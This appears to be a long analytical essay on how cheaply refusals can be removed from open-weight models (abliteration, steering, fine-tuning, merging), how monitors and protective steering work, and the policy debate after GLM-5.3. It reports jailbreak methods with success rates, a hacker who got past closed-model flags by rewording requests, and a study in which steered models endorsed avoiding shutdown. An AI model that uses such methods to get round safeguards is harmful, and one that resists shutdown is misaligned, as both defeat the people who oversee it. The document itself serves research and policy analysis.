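Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested the same idea with the operation abliteration uses, removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, and the model's score on moral judgements hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). The starting rate was low, so there were few refusals to remove.

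OLMo-3's developer also publishes versions from earlier stages of training, which show when each ability appeared. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral content were close to their pretrained form well before the main training run ended, and safety training rotated them without rebuilding them. The refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest precursor in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that later training built the refusal mechanism largely from scratch. But Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models already refused many harmful requests and refusal directions carried over between base and tuned versions, which suggests that later training strengthened an existing mechanism.

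The refusal mechanism seems to respond to different things in different models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3 and measured how refusals and moral judgements changed. Refusals depended on a narrow signal of harm and hardly at all on the wider moral content. A less conclusive comparison on other models suggested that refusals in Llama-3.1-8B do depend on that wider content. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that open models represent right and wrong but don't use that information when refusing.

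If recognition and refusal are separate, developers could try to tie them together. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions, with the aim of making a model harder to jailbreak without reducing its general abilities.

### Monitoring and protective steering

The same directions can also be used protectively. The simplest use is monitoring, which doesn't change the model. A host can calculate r · h while the model runs and raise an alarm when the value is high. Researchers have found directions for traits such as sycophancy, and Zhong and Li describe 2025 work that used these "persona vectors" to monitor and control a model's character. They also describe the "assistant axis", which is the difference between a model's average activations when it keeps to its usual assistant persona and when a prompt disrupts that persona. Subtracting an unwanted trait's vector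 is ordinary steering with a negative a.

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor, Latent Guard, from a model's own representation of harm. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Since fine-tuning leaves the representation of harm largely intact, a hosting company might be able to use such a monitor on models that customers have altered. Like a host's other safeguards, the monitor would not cover copies that people run themselves.

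Protective steering that adds the same refusal vector for every prompt also pushes the model towards refusing harmless ones. *AlphaSteer* (2025) deals with this by making the added vector depend on the activation, so that it is close to zero for harmless prompts. In the two-number example, a matrix M with the rows (−0.6, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.8) would do this. Multiplying M by the harmless average (1, 1) gives (0, 0), and multiplying it by the harmful average (4, 5) gives (0.6, 0.8), which is r. Adding M h to each activation h therefore pushes the harmful average towards refusal and leaves the harmless one unchanged. In one AlphaSteer test, a jailbreak prompt that the ordinary model answered had activations on the border between the harmless and malicious groups. With steering, the model refused it, while the activations for a benign prompt hardly moved.

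Anyone who has the weights can reverse this kind of protection. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that steering made a model more robust to a jailbreak prompt, and warns that reversing the steering direction may make a model less safe. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) describes the general problem as a conflict between authorised steering by builders and unauthorised steering by attackers. He tested steering by adding short text to prompts, without editing activations. With one addition, a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model proposed or endorsed tactics such as avoiding shutdown in 81.7% of its valid responses, and with another in 2.8%. If builders can steer an open model this easily, other people probably can too.

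### When harmless steering weakens refusals

A person can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) played the role of a developer who wants a more useful product. They made one vector to reduce unnecessary refusals and another to make a model answer in JSON, a structured format other programs can read. They built both from harmless data and tested them on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

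Both vectors worked as intended. The first cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the second raised Llama-2-7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. But on 400 harmful requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak, the first vector also raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, as could be expected from a vector that discourages refusal. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%, which is more surprising because that vector has no obvious connection with safety.

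Steering also made deliberate attacks more effective. One automated jailbreak method succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama-2-7B, 88.75% against the JSON-steered version, and 95% against the version steered towards compliance. The attacker could only send prompts and read the replies, so a developer who steers a model can create a weakness that customers can exploit.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from how a reply begins. A model chooses each word based on the words before it, so a reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. Steering changed the probabilities of the first few words most. A JSON reply opens with a bracket where it might have opened with an apology, and the model continues from the bracket.

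Their second explanation concerns the activations. Suppose a model refuses when the score r · h is high enough. Steering changes the score to

r · (h + a v) = r · h + a (r · v)

If r · v is −0.5 and a is 4, every prompt's score falls by 2, even though nobody chose v to affect refusal. In a two-dimensional picture of the activations, each vector moved about 60% of the harmful prompts onto the harmless side. Such pictures distort distances, so they are more useful as illustrations than as proof.

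Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the overlap more directly in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models, with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, towards or away from traits such as openness, sycophancy and hallucination. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were usually under 15 points.

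A trait's name was a poor predictor of how steering towards it affected a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems, for instance, made models harder to jailbreak. The cosine similarity between a steering vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. For one type of jailbreak, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation in effect between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. Among the Qwen models, the same cosine similarity had a larger effect in larger models.

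Li and colleagues removed the overlap by applying the removal formula to the steering vector itself, replacing v with v − r (r · v), which leaves no component along the refusal direction. This reduced the average change in jailbreak success by only about 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Overlap with one direction therefore predicts the damage well but directly causes only a modest part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from other refusal directions, which would fit the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found, or from later layers that recreate the removed component.

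Xiong and colleagues added harmful prompts to the data they used to estimate the compliance vector. In early tests, this kept the gain in usefulness and made the steered models more resistant to jailbreaks than ordinary compliance steering did. They recommend that developers test a model with steering on before deployment, and again whenever the vector or its strength changes.

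## Three views of what cheap edits mean for open-weight models

Nearly everyone who argues about open weights accepts that people can remove a model's refusals, but they disagree about what should follow. Some would judge a release by what edited copies of the model can do, and would delay or withhold certain weights. Others think edits give no good reason to restrict weights. A third group focuses on what happens after release and wants to place duties on the people who edit, host and deploy models.

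The argument intensified in July 2026, when the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of technology companies signed a letter opposing such restrictions. According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft.

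### Judging a release by its edited copies

The case for judging a release this way runs in six steps:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply.
2. The edited model keeps nearly all of the original's abilities.
3. So a developer who publishes the weights is in effect publishing the edited model too, and should test that model before deciding.
4. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards.
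5. Some models have abilities that would do serious harm if anyone could use them without safeguards.
6. For those models, the developer should delay the weights, release them in stages or keep them back.

Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3 supports the first two steps for one large model. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers abliterated GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars and saw no loss on science questions. Abliteration got around the model's refusals every time. The researchers also tried two other methods, with 50 attempts at each. Telling the model it was taking part in a security exercise worked 64% of the time, and writing the opening of its reasoning as though it had already decided to help worked 92% of the time. Of the three methods, someone using Claude through Anthropic's interface can try only the security-exercise story, and Claude refused it.

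The fifth step depends on how capable the model is. In ExploitBench, one of Anthropic's tests, a model must turn a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a complete, working exploit. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

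CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. On CAISI's own version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI places GLM-5.3 further from the frontier than Anthropic does, but both describe a model that can do serious offensive work.

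Delay can be useful even if it is temporary. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A head start of that length helps only if software makers fix the bugs and users install the fixes in time.

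Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) state this position most generally in *Beyond the Binary*. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and want developers to open a model in tiers, with each step depending on evidence that the developers can manage the risks. They observe that one company can currently judge a model too dangerous to open while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing.

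Özcan and colleagues also warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. That goes a little too far, because several years of open releases without a catastrophe are some evidence that similar models are safe, though little evidence about much more capable ones. Their stronger point is that a developer who waits for clear evidence of harm may get it only after publishing the weights.

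Anthropic's chief executive doesn't want a general ban on open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) writes that open weights without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that his main worry, that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, has little to do with whether anyone publishes the weights. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for powerful models, open or closed. He also rejects the claim that open weights inherently make AI safer, according to *Anthropic Rejects Open-Weight AI Ban, Focuses on Safety* (2026).

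Mandatory testing could still come close to a ban for the most capable models. If edits are always cheap and clean, testing the edited copy amounts to testing the model without safeguards. Refusal training then couldn't help a developer pass, and the rule would simply limit how capable an open-weight model may be. Masnick (2026) makes a similar complaint in the title of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, which goes on to accuse the company of wanting to ban everything that makes them good. Supporters of mandatory testing can accept the limit and argue about where to set it, but they can't also present the test as neutral between open and closed models, because a closed model can pass with safeguards that an open one can't keep.

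Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it competes with Z.ai and has released no open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, describes it as the only major AI laboratory that hadn't signed the industry letter. Lawfare reports a claim by a source close to the Trump administration that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months. None of this changes how often GLM-5.3 built a working exploit, but it is a reason to have others repeat the tests and to examine closely any policy argument based on the results.

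An American testing rule would not have stopped Z.ai, a Chinese company, from publishing GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues ask governments to test the model's successors, which would let defenders know what is coming but wouldn't by itself keep any weights back. Although Z.ai is on the open side of the argument, it accepted that some delay made sense. It held the weights for two weeks after launching the model, for safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

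### Marginal risk and the case for keeping weights open

Opponents of restriction usually object to the fifth and sixth steps. That an edited model can do something dangerous, they say, doesn't show that publishing it makes the world more dangerous. What matters is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

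Suppose a criminal gang could break into 10 companies a year with its present tools, and 12 with an edited copy of a new open model. The marginal risk of releasing the model is 2 break-ins a year, even if the gang uses it for all 12. If the gang could already break into 11 by tricking a closed model, the marginal risk is 1. If the release also lets defenders prevent 3 of the 12, the total is 9, which is 2 fewer than the 11 expected without the release, so the marginal risk is −2.

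The 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, made this comparison central to the debate. It found that research at the time couldn't show how much open models added to several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open weights but not restrict them yet. Both judgements came before open models could build working exploits, so they are now better support for the method than for any conclusion about current models.

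The method's result depends on the choice of baseline. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's hacking ability as level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. An attacker who knew how to get past Opus 4.6's safeguards would have gained little new ability from GLM-5.2. The baseline for GLM-5.3 is harder to choose. Mythos Preview already existed, but most attackers couldn't use it, so the fair baseline is the weaker models they could get. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases that each add one break-in can each look minor even though they add ten in total.

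Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues for openness in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026). He says defenders can use the same models as attackers and can find bugs before they ship their software. Defenders also far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the systems under attack. In his view, defenders have more to gain from AI because skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they like. He adds that attackers have had AI that can write deceptive messages for years, but it hasn't transformed their operations. Saxe concludes that companies should offer strong closed models widely, with monitoring, and that American labs should release open weights more aggressively.

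Saxe accepts that attackers can make an open model more useful than a closed one by removing its safety training and fine-tuning it for attack. He argues that restricting closed models is therefore futile, since attackers have an alternative. But the same premise suggests that open weights help attackers in a way closed models don't, so his case for releasing more open models depends on defenders gaining even more than attackers. The number of defenders doesn't settle that, because a hospital may never install a fix that took a model ten minutes to write, and an attacker needs only one unfixed system.

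Attackers can misuse closed models too. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker with little skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got through by rewording the request. The case counts against Saxe's expectation that monitoring will lead attackers to avoid closed models, and it is good evidence that a closed model's safeguards can fail without anyone changing the weights. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from criminals an "unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should focus on securing computer systems instead.

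Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 study in which ten examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Restricting the release of weights does not prevent this. But a company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect the training data, test the result and close the account. This weakens the comparison with open-weight models, because someone who edits a downloaded copy faces none of those checks. The study does show that a fair test of a closed model should include any changes its customers can make.

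Gomes is more concerned with where people go when they lose access. He notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the GPUs that AI needs. For most other countries, an open model is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without sending data abroad. If Western governments restrict open weights, he expects users to turn to informal channels and to suppliers beyond Western regulation, where nobody can see what they are doing. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips. This shows that people evade controls on chips, but it is less direct evidence about weights, even though files are certainly easier to smuggle.

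He combines his defence of openness with a call for controls in the hardware, such as chips that keep a verifiable record of training runs and limits on computing by chips that don't. These controls suit fine-tuning much better than cheap edits, because a record of training runs could miss both abliteration and interpolation. Hardware controls might still catch someone running the edited model, at least if it is as large as GLM-5.3, which needs data-centre equipment.

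A separate argument for open models is that they help prevent a mass concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change calls this the clearest argument for them, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) extends the concern to government agencies, and adds that a campaign to keep models from bad actors may draw money away from repairing weak infrastructure. The argument about power holds even if marginal risk turns out to be substantial. Accepting it means tolerating some additional misuse in return for less concentrated control, and how much to tolerate depends on values as well as evidence.

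Openness also lets outsiders check what developers say. Researchers discovered the refusal direction in models whose weights anyone could download. Anthropic could abliterate GLM-5.3 and publish the results, but nobody outside the company can do the same to Claude without its permission. Some supporters of openness compare open models with Linux, the open-source operating system, whose flaws a large community finds and fixes. The comparison is imperfect because weights are far harder to read than program code, and an improved version doesn't replace the copies already in use.

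The writer Nathan Lambert put the position most boldly in an October 2026 essay, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign of change. He argued that a leak would have sped up existing trends in cybercrime without creating a new kind of danger. People who feared otherwise had made a testable prediction, he wrote, and it seemed to be wrong.

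A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies handle software. He also noted that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a Firefox user, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit it.

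Lambert's unease is reasonable, but October's disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because their number would rise whether attackers were finding more bugs or defenders were finding them first. He was also more cautious in April, when he acknowledged in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the Mythos case was more nuanced than earlier alarms about more hypothetical risks.

The companies on this side have interests as well. Nvidia, which organised the industry letter, sells the chips that open models run on. Masnick recounts that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence became news. A few weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art, so signing a letter against broad curbs evidently doesn't commit a company to supporting every release.

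### Duties for those who edit, host and deploy

The first two views focus on the original developer's decision to publish. The third starts from the decisions other people make afterward. An editor removes the model's refusals, a hosting platform distributes the result, and a business offers it to customers. Each knows something the developer couldn't have known at release. On this view, it therefore seems fair to give each a duty that matches what they know and control, and to leave harmless uses of the original model alone.

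The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, took this approach in 2024. It divided precautions for open models among the companies that provide them, the people who adapt them, the services that host them and the developers who build applications on them. Someone who adapts a model might have to disclose the edit and repeat the safety tests. A host might have to label edited models or limit access to some of them, and an application developer could filter outputs and watch for abuse.

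People can carry out such duties only if information travels with the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, the description that accompanies a model there, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model.

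| What accompanied the model | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| A stated licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific information | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

The figure for safety information probably makes the cards look more informative than they are, because the survey searched for safety-related keywords. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contain only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone tested it. Cards also rarely disclose which other models supplied training data or feedback. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, which suggests that user demand won't fix the problem.

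A model's licence can conflict with its developer's use policy. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the models came with permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which grant rights to use and modify the model for any purpose. A developer who also publishes a list of forbidden uses is trying to prohibit what the licence allows. Alibaba's Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, are in roughly this position. Most use the Apache licence, and their cards don't mention the company's usage policy.

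Chae and colleagues propose three changes that would work together. A standard safety card would list a model's ancestors, the source of its safety training and the results of realistic tests. Developers would share templates for use policies, and new licences written for open-weight models would make those policies binding. One of the researchers also works for NAVER, a South Korean internet company that develops AI models, so the company has some stake in the outcome. However, the proposals would also mean more paperwork for developers.

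The obvious objection is that the people who matter most will ignore these requirements. A criminal who abliterates a model at home won't fill in a safety card. Vonk describes someone who strips out the refusals and posts the result as "a third party answerable to no one", and a duty doesn't help much if nobody can identify the person who owes it. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes anyway. Gomes, who proposes liability as one of several controls, accepts that it gives commercial companies an incentive but doesn't address non-commercial misuse.

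A good reply is that most editors are not criminals. Some weaken a model's safeguards by accident, as with the harmless fine-tunes and steering vectors already described, and would probably run another test if a platform or customer required one. Businesses that deploy edited models can be identified and have money to lose. A platform that stops hosting a dangerous edited model makes it a little harder for casual users to find, though a determined attacker can make another copy. These duties could therefore greatly reduce careless harm while doing little about the attackers who worry Anthropic.

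Advocates of downstream duties can also object that a ceiling on open releases would deprive every legitimate user of a model because some people might edit it. They can object to openness without duties because it leaves customers unable to tell whether the model they are talking to still has its safeguards. Supporters of open weights can answer that heavy duties would drive hosts and editors into less visible channels, as Gomes fears restrictions on access would. Supporters of restriction can answer that duties imposed after release allow someone to be punished for a catastrophe but can't undo it.

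### The factual questions in dispute

People can combine these positions, and many do. Some of the remaining disagreement is about values, such as how much misuse is a reasonable price for spreading control of AI more widely. Much of it, however, turns on questions that evidence could answer:

- Do edits stay cheap on the largest models, and do the edited models keep their abilities?
- How well do a developer's tests of the original model predict what edited copies will do?
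- Can a developer build safeguards that survive editing, or at least make it expensive?
- How much can attackers do with an edited open model that they couldn't do with other tools, including closed models they have tricked?
- Do defenders gain more than attackers from open weights, and do a few months' head start change the balance?
- If one country restricts releases, do fewer people get dangerous models, or do they get them from somewhere else?
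- Can an investigator tell which model an edited copy came from, and who edited it?
- Can laws, licences and platform rules bind the people who edit, host and deploy these models, including those who hide their names?
- How much of the misuse seen so far has involved edited models?

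## Whether edits stay cheap and clean on the largest models

The editor pays once for the computing needed to make an edit, and everyone who runs the edited model pays for the computing to run it. The model may also lose some of its abilities. This loss is harder to measure than either of the computing costs, and most of the careful measurements come from models far smaller than GLM-5.3.

### Making the edit

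Anthropic's team used about 2,200 GPU-hours to abliterate GLM-5.3, at a cost of roughly $4,400, according to Vonk's account. That would take between eleven and twelve days on a server with eight GPUs. The team estimated that people who had done the job before would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200, which is just over three days on the same server. Both figures work out at $2 per GPU-hour, so they appear to cover rented computing but not the researchers' time.

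The subtraction can't account for much of that, because it is quick even in a file of more than a terabyte. The rest presumably went on running the model, trying different versions of the edit and testing them. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) edited 24 open models, ranging from 0.6 billion weights to about 1 trillion in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, using roughly 600 GPU-hours in total. A large model therefore doesn't necessarily take much compute to edit, although getting a good result on a particular one may take many attempts.

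Merging can cost even less, because interpolating weights needs storage rather than GPUs. Two models the size of GLM-5.2 take up about 3 terabytes, and the merged model adds another 1.5. But someone who wants to remove refusals by merging needs a related model that already lacks them, and one may not exist for a newly released frontier model.

Fine-tuning can also be cheaper than abliteration. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on a single GPU for less than $200, cutting its refusal rate to about 1%. They spent less than a twentieth of what Anthropic did, though on a much smaller and older model.

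### How completely the refusals disappear

GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the edit and between 2% and 12% afterwards. The edited model complied in all 50 runs of the simulated test described earlier, which is compatible with these rates because the test used different requests and 50 runs is a small number. A model that refused 6% of the time would have nearly a 5% chance of complying 50 times in a row. The remaining refusals do little to stop a user, who can reword the request and try again.

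Hadetskyi and colleagues had more mixed results. They work for Cracken AI, a security company that wants models for authorised hacking, and they tried to remove refusals of cybersecurity requests while keeping other refusals. On their own prompts, Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, and it still refused 75% of requests about violence and every request for explicit content. But on prompts from established tests, its refusals of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%. The researchers found that edited models complied most readily with requests similar to those used to find the refusal direction, so an edit's measured success can depend heavily on the test prompts.

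The same procedure had no effect on Mistral Large, which has 123 billion weights. Model size predicted the effect poorly. Refusals fell by as much as 38.9 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but by only 1.4 points in Qwen3-14B. The type of safety training was a better predictor. Architecture also had some influence. Most of the largest open models in the study use a mixture of experts, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each word. The edit was somewhat less effective on these models on average, perhaps because refusal is spread across many layers and experts.

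The contrast with Anthropic's experiment is clearest in GLM-4.7, an earlier Z.ai model with 355 billion weights. Hadetskyi and colleagues call it fully resistant in one passage and partly susceptible in another, but either way it changed far less than GLM-5.3 did.

Differences in aim and effort probably explain most of this. Anthropic spent 2,200 GPU-hours on one model and had no reason to preserve any of its refusals. Hadetskyi and colleagues applied one standard procedure to 24 models and judged it partly by what it left unchanged. They acknowledge that other tools can abliterate the models that resisted, but say those tools remove refusals on every subject. They also report that publicly available "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2 refuse no more than 20% of requests in any category. The models resisted a quick, selective edit, but most people who want an unrestricted model don't need a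 selective one.

### What the model loses

GLM-5.3 scored no lower on science questions after Anthropic's edit, which is good evidence that the edit left its scientific knowledge intact. It is weaker evidence that the edit did no harm on long tasks, where a small error at one step can spoil everything after it.

In smaller models, the measured effect of an edit can depend on the test used. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights before and after several edits. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense changed by less than 2 points. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, the changes ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8.

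Yi-1.5-9B lost the most, falling from 70.9% to 52.1% after one edit. Two other edits of the same model scored 70.5% and 72.4%, so abliteration doesn't always do this much damage. But Young didn't adjust the edits to remove equal numbers of refusals, so the less damaging ones may have removed fewer.

Young also edited eight models with the same automated program, after which each model still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful requests. The models that refused more of these requests also tended to show larger changes in their predictions on harmless prompts (a correlation of 0.87). For some models, then, an edit can leave many refusals in place while also altering ordinary behaviour. None of the eight had more than about 12 billion weights.

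Hadetskyi and colleagues studied much larger models but measured ability only with a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The biggest loss was 2.8 points, in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. No other model's score changed by more than 0.6 points. This is reassuring about knowledge, but testing with MMLU alone can miss most of the damage from an edit. The edit that lowered Yi-1.5-9B's mathematics score by 18.8 points lowered its MMLU score by only 1.6 points.

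Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, ran a more demanding test, comparing original and abliterated versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash (the smaller relative of GLM-5.3) on the same security tasks. The models worked as agents, using tools over many steps to exploit known flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench) or to write an input that triggers a described bug (CyberGym). The table shows the results alongside those from the other two studies.

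| Model | Test | Change after abliteration, in percentage points | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | GSM8K | −18.8 to +1.5, depending on the edit | Young |
| DeepSeek-7B | GSM8K | −4.5 to −0.2, depending on the edit | Young |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | −0.9 to −0.2, depending on the edit | Young |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MMLU | −2.8 | Hadetskyi and colleagues |
| 23 other models, including Kimi K2 | MMLU | No more than 0.6 either way | Hadetskyi and colleagues |
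| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | CVE-Bench, 78 tasks | −3.8 | Zabihi and Pelaseyed |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | CyberGym, 120 tasks | +1.7 | Zabihi and Pelaseyed |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | CVE-Bench, 78 tasks | 0 | Zabihi and Pelaseyed |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | CyberGym, 120 tasks | +11.7 | Zabihi and Pelaseyed |

The two DeepSeek differences are only three and two tasks, which could easily be chance. The edited GLM model's gain on CyberGym, from 22 successes to 36, is statistically clear, but the cause is uncertain. An AI reviewer found no refusals in the excerpts it read from the original models' runs, so the edited model may not have gained by refusing less. The GLM ranking was also reversed on the same 120 tasks when the versions tested were served by outside companies. Overall, the results show no general improvement and no large general loss, though a loss of a few points could go unnoticed in samples this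 small. Zabihi and Pelaseyed also cite an earlier study by David and Gervais of 1,500 security-agent runs, in which abliterated models did much better than the originals in some model families and worse in others.

An edit can also change a model's judgement in ways ability tests aren't designed to detect. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked original and abliterated versions of two models, with 26 billion and 30 billion weights, to predict whether 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall each week. Across 21,600 predictions, the edited Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. The original models never refused the task, so the change was a side effect of the edit. The edited models still followed the required format, and none of the four models showed any skill at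 picking shares. Gemma became slightly less confident in its predictions and Qwen more confident. One financial task can't show how widely such changes extend, but a business that replaces a model with its abliterated version can't assume that only the refusals have changed.

Some apparent damage may not be caused by the edit. The abliterated Gemma model that Fafuła downloaded came with an outdated chat template, the file that arranges instructions and messages into the text a model receives. The template garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded those results and reran the test with the correct one. An ordinary user might have concluded that abliteration had made the model worse.

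### Running the edited model

Abliteration doesn't make a model smaller, so the edited GLM-5.3 still needs data-centre hardware. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, nearly seven times the 32 gigabytes of memory on a top consumer graphics card. If GLM-5.3 is about as large as GLM-5.2, a copy that fits in 217 gigabytes must be heavily compressed, which can itself reduce a model's abilities. Even the "Flash" models aren't small. Zabihi and Pelaseyed ran GLM-5.3-Flash on four data-centre GPUs and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on eight.

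People can rent such hardware. At the rate of $2 per GPU-hour implied by Anthropic's figures, eight GPUs cost $16 an hour, so 75 hours of use would cost as much as an experienced team's edit. A month of continuous use would cost nearly $12,000. Many individuals who might misuse the largest models could not afford that, but a profitable criminal group could.

The cost of making the edit hardly limits access, because only one person has to pay it. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. If 1,000 people download a copy that cost $4,400 to make, that works out to $4.40 each, and none of them needs to know how abliteration works.

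A high failure rate among editors also gives little protection if the best result is shared freely. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of producing a good edit of a new model. If ten teams try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that resists one team's method may resist similar ones. People downloading edited models still have to work out which copy is the good one, and Zabihi and Pelaseyed caution that the label "abliterated" is only the publisher's description.

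Hosting could also remove the hardware barrier, since a customer would need only an account. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects an underground market in access to open models that are close to the frontier, like the markets in malware and stolen passwords. Prices could be low because many customers can share one server. Vonk mentions an eight-hour session with GLM-5.3-Flash that would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Saxe's prediction is plausible, but such a service would have weaknesses that a private copy doesn't. The operator would have to rent or own data-centre hardware, take payments and find customers, all of which can attract the police, and customers would have to let a criminal see their prompts.

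### Consequences for the three views

People who want to judge a release by its edited copies are right that a developer should expect someone to remove the refusals, even from a very large model. They have less reason to assume that every edited copy is as good as the original. Their proposal is easier to carry out because editing takes so little compute. A developer that can afford to train a frontier model can spare 2,200 GPU-hours to abliterate it before release and test the result.

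Supporters of open weights can fairly point out that many people lack the hardware to run the largest models. This reduces the marginal risk from individuals more than from organised groups, and the effect would shrink if illicit hosting became common. Failed edits offer little reassurance, partly because an attacker may not need an edit. In Anthropic's simulation, abliteration worked only eight percentage points more often than writing the opening of GLM-5.3's reasoning for it.

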